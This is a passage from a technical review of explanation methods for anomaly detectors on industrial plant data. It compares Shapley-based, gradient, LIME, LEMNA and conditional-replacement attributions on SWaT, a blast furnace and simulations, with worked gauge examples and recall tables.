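The savings in computing time depend less on the type of detector. Kernel SHAP used 3,428 combinations for the 690 inputs, which with 500 background windows required 1.7 million detector runs for one explanation. Franco de la Peña and colleagues set one second, SWaT's recording interval, as the limit for live use. Kernel SHAP exceeded this limit more often than ShaTS did and took longer as the window grew. ShaTS needed almost the same time for windows of 2 to 60 seconds because the number of sensors stayed at 44. With 8,000 combinations and 320 background windows, Kernel SHAP ran out of memory.

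### Groups that the data suggest

In ShaTS an engineer chooses the groups, whereas *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) derives them from the data. It measures how strongly the variables in each pair depend on each other in the training data and clusters the variables accordingly. For each cluster, it then cuts the window into segments at the points where the behaviour changes. Each player is one cluster of variables during one segment. On data from an electrical transformer, with 7 variables and 128 time steps, this reduced 896 inputs to about 24 players.

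Kim and Park compared their method with five others based on Shapley values, using data on body movements, transformer load, heart recordings and share prices. They deleted the inputs with the highest shares and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Their method did best on all four data sets, though only narrowly on the transformer data (26.5 against 24.4 for the runner-up). On artificial data with a known answer, it recovered the relevant inputs 24.4% better than the next-best method. Kim and Park point out that this last test may favour their method, because they built the artificial patterns from the same kind of groups that the method uses.

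With the same number of sampled combinations on the transformer data, the new method took 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.03 for Kernel SHAP. But it was on average 3.4 times faster than TimeSHAP, which scores each time step separately.

None of the four data sets involved anomaly alarms, for which the clustering has a drawback. Three gauges on one tank depend strongly on each other, so the software would probably put them in one cluster. If one gauge froze, the explanation would give the full score to the tank without identifying the gauge. That would still help an operator find the right tank among many, but finding the frozen gauge would require a finer method, such as comparing the gauges directly.

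### The same alarm explained twice

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA all draw random samples, so explaining the same alarm twice can give two different rankings. In the gauge example, suppose the software estimates the Shapley values by restoring the real readings in random order. If it tries only one order, whichever of B and C comes first raises the score from 0 to 6 and gets all 6 points, so the software would attribute the alarm to that gauge alone.

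Each gauge's average share approaches 3 over many draws, but slowly. The typical error of B's share is 0.95 after 10 draws and 0.3 after 100, and halving the error takes four times as many draws. After 10 draws, about three runs in four would still rank one gauge above the other, although the two are identical.

Longer windows make this worse if each input has its own share. The rule that gave 3,428 combinations for 690 inputs, about five per share, gives 7,148 for 2,550 inputs, fewer than three per share.

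Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because it gives little weight to copies far from the real input, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling around the input as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME. An engineer can measure the effect on the plant's own data by explaining a few past alarms ten times each and counting how often the top five sensors change. If they change often, the software needs more samples or fewer players.

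The choice of background set is a second source of variation in the shares. Kim and Park explained one example from each of their four data sets with ten different background sets. Kernel SHAP's shares changed the most, while their own method's shares stayed similar. Four examples are not many, but the result fits the gauge calculation, in which moving the reference from (0, 0, 0) to (3, 3, 3) shifts the whole score from the working gauges to the broken one.

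Saliency maps and integrated gradients with a fixed reference involve no random draws, so they return the same ranking every time. But repeating the calculation cannot reveal a bad reference. For example, integrated gradients would assign zero to the frozen gauge on every run.

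## Choosing what to explain and which normal state to compare with

Before running an attribution method, an engineer has to choose which number to explain and which normal readings to compare the alarm with. Either choice can reverse the ranking of the inputs, and the software usually has a default for both.

### The prediction or the deviation

Some monitoring models predict one quantity from other signals, such as a pump's power draw from its flow and outlet pressure, and raise a flag when the measurement is far from the prediction. *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2021) argues that LIME and Shapley values are poorly suited to explaining such a flag. Both methods explain the prediction, while the operator wants to know why the measurement differs from it.

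Suppose that, in standardised units, the model is

power = 2 × flow + 1 × pressure

and that both inputs read 1, so the model predicts 3. LIME returns the slopes, 2 for flow and 1 for pressure. Shapley values with a reference of zero for both inputs also give 2 and 1. Neither calculation uses the measured power. The flow gets 2 and the pressure gets 1 whether the power meter reads 1, 3 or 5, although at 3 there is nothing to explain.

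Explaining the prediction minus the measurement does not solve the problem. Idé and colleagues tried this with both methods and found that the attributions do not depend on the measurement. The measured power stays constant while the software alters the inputs, so it cancels out of every slope and every difference between two runs. It also drops out of integrated gradients, because the derivative of a constant is zero. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, use the term "deviation-agnostic" for this defect.

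Squaring the gap removes the defect. The derivative of the squared gap with respect to the flow is −8 when the meter reads 5, 0 when it reads 3 and 8 when it reads 1. Detectors that sum squared errors therefore already include the deviation in their score. According to Idé and colleagues, the defect also affects the method of Giurgiu and Schumann, which explains the autoencoder's expected value instead of the error.

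### Likelihood compensation

Idé and colleagues propose to look for a small correction to the inputs that would bring the prediction into line with the measurement. They call the correction δ the likelihood compensation, and its entry for each input is that input's score. The software finds the δ that minimises

average over t of [yₜ − f(xₜ + δ)]² / (2σₜ²) + (λ/2) × (δ₁² + … + δ_M²) + ν × (|δ₁| + … + |δ_M|)

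- yₜ is the measured value at time t, xₜ holds the M inputs, and f is the model.
- σₜ² is the model's usual squared error for similar inputs, so a gap counts for less where the model normally predicts badly.
- ν sets the penalty on absolute changes, the kind that ARCANA also uses.
- λ sets the penalty on squared changes. Without it, the search tends to pick one of several correlated inputs at random.

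For the pump, take σ = 1, λ = 0 and ν = 0.4:

| Measured power | Correction to flow | Correction to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.9 | 0 |

The scores now depend on the measurement, and here they mean that a power of 5 would be almost normal if the flow were 0.9 higher than its sensor shows. Likelihood compensation needs no training data and, unlike ARCANA, no derivatives of the model. It estimates the slope by running the model on 1,000 random inputs near the current correction and fitting a straight line to the results. It then moves each correction in proportion to the slope and the remaining gap, pulls all of them a little towards zero, and repeats. If no change to the inputs can reproduce the measurement, the search stops where the slope is zero, and part of the gap stays unexplained.

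Idé and colleagues compared likelihood compensation with distance from average and with the versions of LIME and Shapley values that explain the gap between measurement and prediction. On an artificial sombrero-shaped surface, they took a point where the model predicts about 0.1 and supplied a measurement of 0.2, then one of 0. Only likelihood compensation gave different scores for the two measurements. On Boston house prices, with 13 inputs, all the methods except distance from average put most of the weight on the same few variables. Shapley values took about an hour per house price on a laptop, while likelihood compensation took several seconds. The Shapley scores of the top three variables also varied by 35.3% of the mean when the team resampled the data.

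The most useful test came from an office building in India, where a model predicted hourly electricity use from 12 weather and calendar variables. Around Thursday 19 October, actual use was far from the prediction. The method highlighted the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday, which suggested a weekend pattern of use. The 19th was a national holiday missing from the model's calendar, so nothing was wrong with the building. LIME and distance from average showed little beyond the ordinary weekly pattern. This is one anomaly in one month of data, and the explanation helped only because someone then checked a calendar.

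The method can correct only the inputs, so it cannot identify a fault in the measured output. If a plant's power meter is broken and reads 5, the software still proposes a higher flow. Operators should therefore also consider the output measurement as a possible cause of the alarm. Idé and Abe later extended the method to return a distribution for each score, which shows how uncertain the score is.

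### Three references for one tank

For the gauge readings (0, 3, 3), the frozen gauge A got none of the score when the reference was the average, (0, 0, 0). With (3, 3, 3) as the reference, every combination that keeps A's real reading scores 6 and every other combination scores 0. Restoring A's reading therefore always adds 6, whatever the order, and A gets the whole score. A third candidate is (2, 2, 2), the state in which all three gauges show the mean of the actual readings:

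| Reference | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients give the same shares in all three rows. The attributions in the middle row also equal the squared errors, so that row's reference gives the same ranking as a contribution plot, including the smearing.

All three references are healthy states of the tank, and each row is correct under some assumption about the real level. If the tank is at 0 and gauges B and C both read too high, the first row attributes the alarm to the correct pair. Choosing (3, 3, 3) assumes that B and C are correct, which is part of what the operator wants to find out. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) discusses the same problem in climate models and reports that attributions can vary greatly with the reference, and that using a different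 reference means asking a different question.

The usual default references are zero and the average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that with a zero reference, integrated gradients often passes through inputs the model was not trained on, where the model's derivatives are arbitrary. The average may be no more realistic. An on-off valve that is open half the time has an average position of 0.5, which it never takes. A chemical plant that spends equal time on a 50-to-50 product split and a 90-to-10 split has an average split of 70 to 30, which it may never have run.

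An engineer can measure how much the reference matters by explaining the same past alarms with two or three plausible references. Because sampling methods give different attributions on each run, the comparison should include repeated runs with the same reference. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) used this control to study a different change, grouping a numerical variable into bins. Binning changed SHAP's attributions by more than the variation between runs in every condition. It changed LIME's by more than that variation in only two of six conditions, so in the other four an apparent effect of binning would have been noise.

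### The nearest normal mode

Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, worked out a procedure for choosing the reference separately for each alarm. Their intended user is a technician who looks after thousands of devices and compares a suspicious one with a healthy example. The procedure requires a detector with derivatives, and it goes as follows:

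1. Collect the training readings that the detector scores as almost certainly normal.
2. Cluster them, so that each cluster is a mode of operation such as heating or cooling.
3. Draw a limited number of readings at random from each cluster. Without this step, a common mode could crowd out a rare one.
4. For each alarm, pick the drawn reading that is closest to the anomalous one.
5. Run integrated gradients from that reading to the anomalous one.

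In an example from 36 ventilation units, clustering covered the normal states much better than simple sampling, using fewer than half as many readings.

Sipple and Youssef also prove that two references give almost the same attribution if they are close together, equally far from the anomaly and equally normal. A sparse sample of each mode is therefore enough. The proof doesn't cover references from different modes. In their example, an anomalous point lies equally far from two modes. Compared with one mode, the whole deviation is in variable 1, and compared with the other, it is all in variable 2. They regard both attributions as valid, but a slight change in the distances would decide which machine an operator is sent to.

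The distance measure can also change the explanation. Sipple and Youssef accept either the straight-line distance or the sum of the absolute differences. For the gauge readings (0, 3, 3), the nearest healthy state by straight-line distance is (2, 2, 2), which assigns a third of the score to the working gauges. By the sum of absolute differences it is (3, 3, 3), which assigns the whole score to gauge A. The sum of absolute differences favours healthy states that differ from the alarm in few variables, which suits cases where a single sensor is broken.

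They tested the procedure on a ventilation unit with a failing temperature sensor (12 variables) and on a small aircraft with a partly failed fuel pump (16 variables). Technicians marked the relevant variables, and the label divided a total of 1 equally among them. The error is the average gap between a variable's share and its label. An attribution of zero for every variable is a useful yardstick, and its error follows directly from the formula:

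| Data | Integrated gradients, nearest reference | SHAP | LIME | Zero for every variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| Ventilation unit | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 8.3% |

Their method had the lowest error of the three, but its error was only slightly lower than that of an empty explanation. This is partly because the measure counts misplaced blame twice, once for the variable that should have received it and once for the variable that did. The measure also doesn't show how often the top-ranked variable was a relevant one. SHAP and LIME did not use the nearest reference, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of that reference from the benefit of integrated gradients. Each data set contains a single fault.

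### Replacement values that fit the other sensors

Methods that query the detector with altered readings require the same choice for each value they replace. Marginal replacement draws the new value from all normal recordings of that sensor, regardless of the other sensors' readings. Conditional replacement draws it only from normal recordings in which the other sensors' readings are similar to the current ones.

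Marginal replacement creates plant states that cannot occur, such as one tank at two levels at once. A detector that models the relations between sensors will score such a state as abnormal, so replacing a healthy reading can raise the anomaly score.

The simplest attribution of this kind replaces one sensor at a time and records how much the score falls on average. For (0, 3, 3), the results are:

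| Gauge | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.67 | 6 |
| B | −0.67 | 1.5 |
| C | −0.67 | 1.5 |

With marginal replacement, the score rises slightly whichever gauge the software replaces, so the explanation contains no information. With conditional replacement, the software replaces gauge A's reading by looking for normal moments when B and C both read 3. A also read 3 at those moments, and using that value brings the score to zero. For gauge B, no normal moment has A at 0 and C at 3, so the software uses the closest ones, when A and C both read 1.5. This lowers the score only to 4.5.

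The conditional column is identical to the reconstruction-based contributions of Alcala and Qin. Conditional replacement extends their idea to detectors for which no formula exists, and it has the same weakness when several sensors are faulty.

It is less clear how often unrealistic values cause trouble in practice. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) ran an anomaly detector over the altered copies that LIME generates for a data set with numerical and categorical variables. The detector flagged 35.90% of them, against 10.10% of held-out real observations. LIME's top-ranked variable differed from the one obtained with realistic copies in 90.0% of cases. But the detector flagged only 4.81% of copies made by shuffling every variable separately, almost the same as the 4.20% for copies that kept the variables together. Shuffling is marginal replacement, so in this test the problem came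 from the values LIME invented, and breaking the relations between variables hardly mattered. Those relations are much tighter in a plant with redundant gauges and mass balances, so a detector trained on them should react more strongly when they are broken.

A less demanding option is to keep marginal replacement and repair the result. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this for computer network traffic. The software fills the gaps using only normal records, then adjusts each mixed record until it passes a set of validity checks. A water works could do the same with the tank equation, recalculating the level whenever the software replaces a flow. The repaired readings could still violate relationships that nobody had written down as equations.

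### Conditional attribution

Mishra and colleagues apply conditional replacement to whole windows. For each sensor j, their software finds the K normal windows that best match the flagged window W on all the other sensors. It then swaps in sensor j's readings from each of these windows in turn:

φ_j = (1/K) × Σ [ f(W) − f(W with sensor j taken from W′) ]

Here f is the detector's score, and the sum runs over the K matching windows W′. Using K randomly chosen normal windows instead would give the marginal version.

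They also prove a limit on how far the two versions can differ:

|φ_j conditional − φ_j marginal| ≤ L × W₁

L is the steepest rate at which the score can change as sensor j's readings change. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the sensor's matching readings and all its normal readings, which is the average distance one would have to shift the first set to turn it into the second. If a sensor is unrelated to the others, the two sets are the same, so W₁ is zero and the choice makes no difference. For a gauge with two duplicates, the choice can make a large difference. If gauge A's normal readings lie between −3 and 3, W₁ is 3, L is 8 and the limit is 24, while the actual difference is 6.67. The limit shows where the choice could matter, but it does not prove that the conditional answer is right.

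Finding matching windows is the hard part because distances between lists of 2,550 numbers depend heavily on irrelevant fluctuations. Mishra and colleagues therefore compress the windows first. One variant of their method uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that summarises each window in eight numbers. The other uses UMAP, which maps each window to ten numbers while keeping similar windows close together. Both then use the three nearest windows.

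These are the results on SWaT, with the same detector for every method. The first row is what a random ranking of 51 variables would achieve:

| Method | Top-3 recall | Top-5 recall | Top-10 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.196 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.138 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.513 | 0.601 |
| Conditional, UMAP | 0.481 | 0.523 | 0.638 |
| Conditional, VAE | 0.537 | 0.601 | 0.694 |

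Kernel SHAP did no better than chance. The VAE variant beat ShaTS with all five detectors that Mishra and colleagues tried, by between 0.08 and 0.14 in top-3 recall. (Four causal methods in the same comparison all did worse than ShaTS on SWaT.)

Average recall was 0.537, but results varied sharply between attacks. The VAE variant placed every manipulated variable in the top three for 17 of the 36 attacks and some of them for another five. For the remaining 14, more than a third of the attacks, it placed none there, so an operator who checked three sensors per alarm would have found nothing wrong. The UMAP variant also missed 14 attacks, ten of which were the same. Checking both lists would therefore leave ten attacks unexplained. Checking five sensors on the VAE list alone would also leave ten, with less work.

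The fault may cause some of the misses by changing the readings that the software uses for matching. In the SWaT attack with the forged level reading, the controller switched on the outlet pump, as it should for a full tank. The normal windows that best match a running pump and a high outflow are probably from times when the tank really was full. Their level readings are also high, so swapping them in would hardly lower the anomaly score, and the forged signal would get a small share. Marginal replacement would at least compare the forged level with ordinary ones.

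The settings also affect accuracy. Top-3 recall for the VAE variant was 0.592 with windows of 5 time steps, 0.537 with 50 and 0.287 with 200. Using a single matching window gave 0.472, and using more than three added very little. An explanation took about 22 seconds, compared with 19 for Kernel SHAP, which is acceptable for explaining an alarm once but too slow for explaining every second of a long alarm.

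It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the matching itself, because ShaTS and Kernel SHAP differ from the new method in more than their reference data. Mishra and colleagues compared matching windows with random ones inside their own method, but they give no recall for the random version. They illustrate the difference with heatmaps, in which random windows attribute the anomaly to several sensors that were not involved.

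### The blast furnace

The same team tried the method on a working blast furnace with Paul Wurth, an engineering company that employs one of them. More than 100 sensors recorded two million observations of temperature, pressure and gas composition. The furnace's cycles last several hours, and a deviation that operators discover late wastes material and energy.

Mishra and colleagues tested the explanations in two ways. They added artificial faults to chosen sensors, including spikes, slow drift, a constant offset and a complete loss of signal, and report that the method consistently identified the affected sensors. Process engineers also reviewed anomalies from the plant's history and judged that the method had identified the correct sensor groups in "nearly all" of them. The paper doesn't report the number of anomalies or an accuracy figure for either test, and the data are confidential.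 It is also easier to agree on a group of sensors than on a single one. The study shows that engineers at one plant found the output sensible, but its results can't be compared with the 14 missed attacks on SWaT.

### When the plant runs in a new way

Every method that looks for a matching normal state assumes that the records contain one. Sipple and Youssef state that the training data must be representative of the data the detector will receive later. Mishra and colleagues leave plants whose behaviour changes over time to future work.

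Suppose a chemical plant has always split production evenly between its two products, and the operators switch to a 90 to 10 split. The nearest normal windows all come from the even split, so the attribution will list the flows, pressures and temperatures that differ between the two modes. The list will be accurate as a comparison with the old mode, but if a feed valve sticks on the same day, the valve will be one more item on it. The holiday in the Indian office building was a mild version of this problem, because the model's inputs could not describe the building's state.

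*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) points out that a ranking can stay the same from one period to the next even when it is no longer faithful to the detector. The paper warns that when the inputs shift but their relation to the outcome does not, the link between explanation and decision may weaken unnoticed. A stable top five is therefore poor evidence that the reference data are still adequate.

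The distance from an alarm window to the nearest normal window helps show whether the alarm has a suitable reference. An engineer can record how far normal windows usually are from their own nearest neighbours and compare each alarm's distance with that figure. A large distance on nearly all sensors suggests a new operating mode, while a large distance on one or two suggests a fault in a known mode. If the mode appears to be new, the software should report that it has no suitable reference and withhold its ranking of the sensors.

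Adding recordings of the new mode to the reference set is quick and does not require retraining the detector, but someone has to decide whether those recordings are normal. If the valve was already sticking when the plant changed over, its faulty readings would enter the reference set and count as healthy in later explanations.

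## Choosing the moment to explain and combining methods

On a plant that records once a second, a seven-minute fault leaves up to 420 windows to explain, and each attribution method can rank the variables differently for each window. Fung and colleagues made the broadest comparison of attribution methods and explanation times on plant data, testing five detectors and eight attribution methods on 156 manipulations (43 from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 from their altered Tennessee Eastman simulator).

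### Rankings at the moment of detection

Earlier results for error ranking were encouraging but were based on few attacks. Fung and colleagues cite one team that traced eight of ten SWaT attacks by checking one to four top-ranked variables, and another that tested only two attacks.

Their own test follows what a plant would do. For each manipulation, they took the first moment the anomaly score passed the threshold, ranked the variables by their errors at that moment and noted where the manipulated variable ranked. Three of the five detectors are neural networks that forecast every variable. One is a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns over time, and the other two (GRU and LSTM) carry a memory from one time step to the next. Of the two statistical detectors, AR predicts each variable from its own last ten values, and PASAD measures how far each variable has moved from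 its usual course.

| Detector | Events detected | Right variable first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

Even with the CNN, an operator who checked only the top variable would have gone to the wrong place six times out of ten. The CNN also missed 53 of the 156 manipulations, so it raised an alarm and ranked the right variable first in only 26% of all events.

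The statistical detectors did worse because they model each variable separately, so a healthy variable that reacts to the event can look as abnormal as the manipulated one. Some of their detections may also be accidental, and a ranking from an accidental detection can't be expected to point to the event. An event counts as detected if any score during it exceeds the threshold, and these two detectors have a looser threshold, which one normal reading in 200 exceeds. Over a seven-minute event, the chance of at least one such reading would be 88% if the readings were independent, compared with 19% at the neural networks' threshold. False readings tend to come in runs, which lowers both figures.

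Fung and colleagues then tested attribution methods that examine the neural networks themselves. To narrow down the eight methods, they built an artificial benchmark. They took a normal window, recorded the network's forecast and treated that forecast as the true next reading, so the error was exactly zero. They then moved one variable in the window by two standard deviations and checked where each method ranked it. For the CNN on SWaT, the saliency map and SHAP both put the altered variable at position 2.6 on average, and LEMNA put it at 3.8. Error ranking put it at 16.4. These three methods went on to the test with real and simulated events, where error ranking did better than all of them (AvgRank, lower is better):

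| Detector | Error ranking | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.224 | 0.246 |
| GRU | 0.141 | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.242 |
| LSTM | 0.171 | 0.248 | 0.214 | 0.236 |

In the benchmark, the abnormal reading is inside the window that the network receives. In the first second of a real event, however, the window is still entirely normal, and the only abnormal reading is the new one that the software compares with the forecast. Error ranking uses that new reading directly, while the other methods search the window for the cause.

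Error ranking does not always do this well either. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) found that three detectors that were good at detecting anomalies had scores for individual variables that located the abnormal ones hardly better than random guessing. The results were worst for disk faults that affected between 4 and 12 variables on average, and best for anomalies that spread over about 140. A plant fault that starts in one sensor is more like the disk faults.

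### Early and late windows

Attack 10 on SWaT, in the numbering of Fung and colleagues, shows why the moment of explanation matters. The SWaT team set the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504, to 16, and the reverse-osmosis stage began to shut down. The sensor's own error was too small to trigger an alarm. The GRU detector raised one more than 100 seconds later, after other variables had reacted to the shutdown and added their errors to the total.

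An engineer could explain this event with any of three 50-second windows:

- A window that ends when the event starts holds only normal readings, so it contains nothing abnormal to trace.
- A window that ends at detection holds the false reading throughout, but also the reactions of many other variables.
- A window that starts with the event holds the false reading in every row, and the reactions have had less than a minute to develop.

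If the flag comes 5 seconds after the event starts, 45 of the 50 rows in the window are normal. From 50 seconds on, every row belongs to the event. Fung and colleagues sorted the CNN's detections by this delay and calculated AvgRank for each group. (They count in time steps, which are seconds on SWaT.)

| Delay before detection | Events | Error ranking | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
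| Under 50 seconds | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50 to 99 seconds | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 seconds or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

All four methods did worst on events that the CNN detected within 50 seconds, which were half of its detections. LEMNA's score of 0.388 is not far from the 0.5 of a random ranking. Early alarms are good for the plant, but explanations computed that early are the least reliable.

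The evidence against late windows is weaker. The saliency map and SHAP got worse again after 100 seconds with all three networks, as expected if side effects fill the window, but error ranking and LEMNA did best of all on the CNN's late detections. The three groups also contain different events, and the middle one has only ten, so part of the difference may come from the events themselves.

### When the window starts with the event

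To compare moments on the same events, Fung and colleagues used the labelled start of each manipulation and explained the window that begins there. For the CNN, AvgRank changed as follows:

| Method | Window ends at detection | Window starts with the event | Window starts with the event, events the CNN missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ranking | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.334 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.164 | 0.180 |
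| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.172 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.106 |

On a plant with 51 variables, LEMNA's improvement moves the manipulated variable from about 13th place to 6th. LEMNA improved as much with the GRU (0.242 to 0.083) and the LSTM (0.236 to 0.107). Fung and colleagues conclude that machine-learning methods beat error ranking when the window starts with the event, but that result comes mainly from LEMNA, because the saliency map and SHAP only roughly matched error ranking. Error ranking became slightly worse with the GRU and the LSTM.

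LEMNA worked about as well on the 53 events that the CNN missed. Error ranking did much worse on them because it has little to rank when an event causes no large error. The manipulated variable can evidently influence the network's forecasts enough for an attribution to find it even when the total error stays below the threshold. An operator who notices trouble another way, such as from a laboratory sample, could therefore ask for an explanation even without an alarm.

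All these figures depend on knowing when the event started, which nobody knows on a real plant. The start is hardest to estimate for a missed event, because there is no alarm to count back from. Running the software over every quiet hour would not help, because it would also rank the variables for normal periods.

### Explaining stored data at several moments

Because the start of the anomaly is unknown, Fung and colleagues do not recommend one fixed moment to explain it. They advise plants to also compute explanations afterwards from the data historian, the database of past readings, so that operators can use their knowledge of the process to find a good moment.

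An engineer could set up the software to explain the window that ends at detection, several earlier windows, and others that end 25, 50 and 75 seconds later. If one variable ranks first in nearly every window, that is better evidence than a single ranking. If a variable ranks first early on and then drops as others rise, the event may have begun there. LEMNA takes about ten seconds per explanation, so six windows take about a minute.

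The software can also estimate when the event started. ShaTS, the grouped version of Shapley values, can show which seconds of a window contributed most to the score. Mishra and colleagues do something similar by replacing one sensor's readings in one short stretch of the window at a time. Neither study tested whether using the estimated start improves the rankings.

Mishra and colleagues also introduced a measure of how early and how steadily a method identifies the right variable:

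E = 1 − (delay until a responsible variable first enters the top k) / (duration of the event)

A = share of the event during which a responsible variable is in the top k

score = 2 × E × A / (E + A)

Suppose an event lasts 420 seconds, and the right sensor enters the top three after 42 seconds and is there for 252 seconds in total. Then E is 0.9, A is 0.6 and the score is 0.72. If the sensor is instead in the top three at the start but only for 42 seconds, E is 1, A is 0.1 and the score is 0.18. In the second case, an operator who looked at a random moment would usually not see the sensor on the list.

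For the top three variables on SWaT, Kernel SHAP scored 0.064, ShaTS 0.422 and both versions of conditional attribution about 0.50. Mishra and colleagues describe the rankings produced by methods that ignore the links between sensors as "flickering".

An error in the assumed detection time can make the cause harder to find. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) found that shifting this time by five minutes on SWaT made a shortlist of 15 variables 17 to 22 percentage points less likely to contain the cause. When the assumed time was too early, the window opened with routine switching of pumps and valves, and the scores that detect sudden changes picked up that switching. The test with a later time could use only 12 of 36 attacks, because the others were too short. Results on data from cloud software hardly changed with shifts of one or two minutes, so findings from that field may not carry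 over to plants.

Late alarms also cause problems for methods that treat the minutes before the alarm as normal. *BARO* (2024), a study of faults in cloud software, found that two such methods lost much of their accuracy when detection was late, because those minutes already included abnormal readings.

Suppose a sensor normally averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and then sticks at 5. Compared with clean data, that reading is 5 standard deviations from the mean. If 20 of the 100 readings before the alarm are already stuck, those 100 readings have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the same reading is only 1.8 standard deviations away. Excluding the last few minutes before the alarm from the comparison data reduces this distortion.

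### Accuracy by type of variable

Fung and colleagues also sorted all 156 events by the kind of variable, using windows that start with the event. For the CNN, AvgRank was:

| Method | Sensors | Continuous actuators | On-off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ranking | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

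The three attribution methods did best on continuous actuators, such as valves that can open to any degree, which were among the hardest variables for error ranking. Fung and colleagues suggest that the attribution methods may capture the links between an actuator and the sensors that respond to it. Error ranking doesn't use those links and ranks variables only by how far each is from its forecast.

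All four methods had trouble with on-off actuators. The saliency map shows how the score would respond if a valve moved slightly from 0 towards 1, which an on-off valve never does. A wrong position also looks harmless numerically. If a valve is open half the time, both positions are exactly one standard deviation from its average. Fung and colleagues recommend that detectors treat such variables as states instead of quantities.

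These differences are harder to interpret because the type of variable overlaps with the source of the data. Of the 60 actuator manipulations, 33 came from the simulator, whose valves move continuously, while SWaT's valves and pumps are mostly on-off. Simulated events may be easier to trace for other reasons, such as cleaner signals.

Larger deviations were easier to trace with every method. The correlation between the size of a deviation (on a logarithmic scale) and the variable's rank ranged from −0.21 to −0.61, so size explains at most about 37% of the variation in rank. The methods therefore help least with small deviations, which operators are also least likely to notice by themselves.

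Accuracy generally fell when an event involved several variables, and LEMNA's fell the most. This matters for ordinary faults too, since one failed power supply can disturb several sensors. However, all the simulated events involved a single variable, so the comparison again mixes the effect of the number of variables with that of the data source.

### A weighted average of three methods

Error ranking worked better for sensors and the attribution methods for continuous actuators, so Fung and colleagues combined them. Their ensemble scales the results of error ranking, the saliency map and LEMNA to make them comparable, and then adds them up with a different rule for each kind of variable:

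sensor: total = error + saliency + LEMNA

actuator: total = error + β × saliency + β × LEMNA

The weight β sets how much more the two attribution methods count for actuators. The software then ranks the variables by their totals. Here is an invented example with one level sensor and one pump:

| Variable | Error | Saliency | LEMNA | Total with β = 1 | Total with β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
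| Level sensor | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pump | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.85 |

The level sensor leads the pump 1.0 to 0.8 without extra weight, but the pump leads 1.85 to 1.0 with a weight of 2.5. The order changes at a weight of about 1.3.

This helps if the pump has failed. But the weight depends only on the kind of variable, so it also raises the scores of healthy pumps. In the SWaT attack with the forged level reading, scores like those in the table would direct the operator to a working pump instead of the forged sensor.

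For the CNN, Fung and colleagues tried a range of weights on each of the three data sets, both at detection and with the window that starts with the event. The best weight was between 1.5 and 3.25 in all six cases, so the choice does not need to be very precise. They chose 2.5 and found that the ensemble beat each of its members at most of the moments tested. Its AvgRank was lowest 25 to 50 seconds after detection. By then, at least half the readings in the window come from the event, even if the alarm was early, and the wait is short compared with the roughly five minutes an operator has for each alarm.

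They chose both the weight and the delay on the same events they used to report the result, which probably makes the ensemble look slightly better than it is. Checking the weight on a plant's own data requires events with known causes, and adding artificial faults to stored recordings could provide some.

An example in the instructions for their software shows how much depends on the moment. For SWaT attack 1 with the CNN, these were the positions of the manipulated variable:

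| Method | At detection | Average over 150 seconds after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Error ranking | 3 | 14.0 |
| Saliency map | 15 | 1.3 |
| LEMNA | 9 | 13.8 |
| Ensemble | not given | 2.8 |

At detection, an operator would have been better off with error ranking than with the saliency map. Over the next two and a half minutes, the saliency map was almost always right, while error ranking became much worse. The ensemble did not perform as well as the saliency map, but nobody could have known beforehand that the saliency map would be best for this event.

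### Why methods disagree

Data scientists in other fields have the same difficulty. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 of them for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The team derived six measures of agreement from these interviews. Four compare the top k variables of two explanations. The simplest is the share of variables that appear in both lists, and the stricter versions also require the same position, the same sign or both. If one method's top three are level, pump and flow, and another's are pump, level and valve, two thirds of the variables match but none is in the same position. The other two measures compare the order of a larger set of variables. One uses a rank correlation, and the other counts the pairs that both explanations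 put in the same order.

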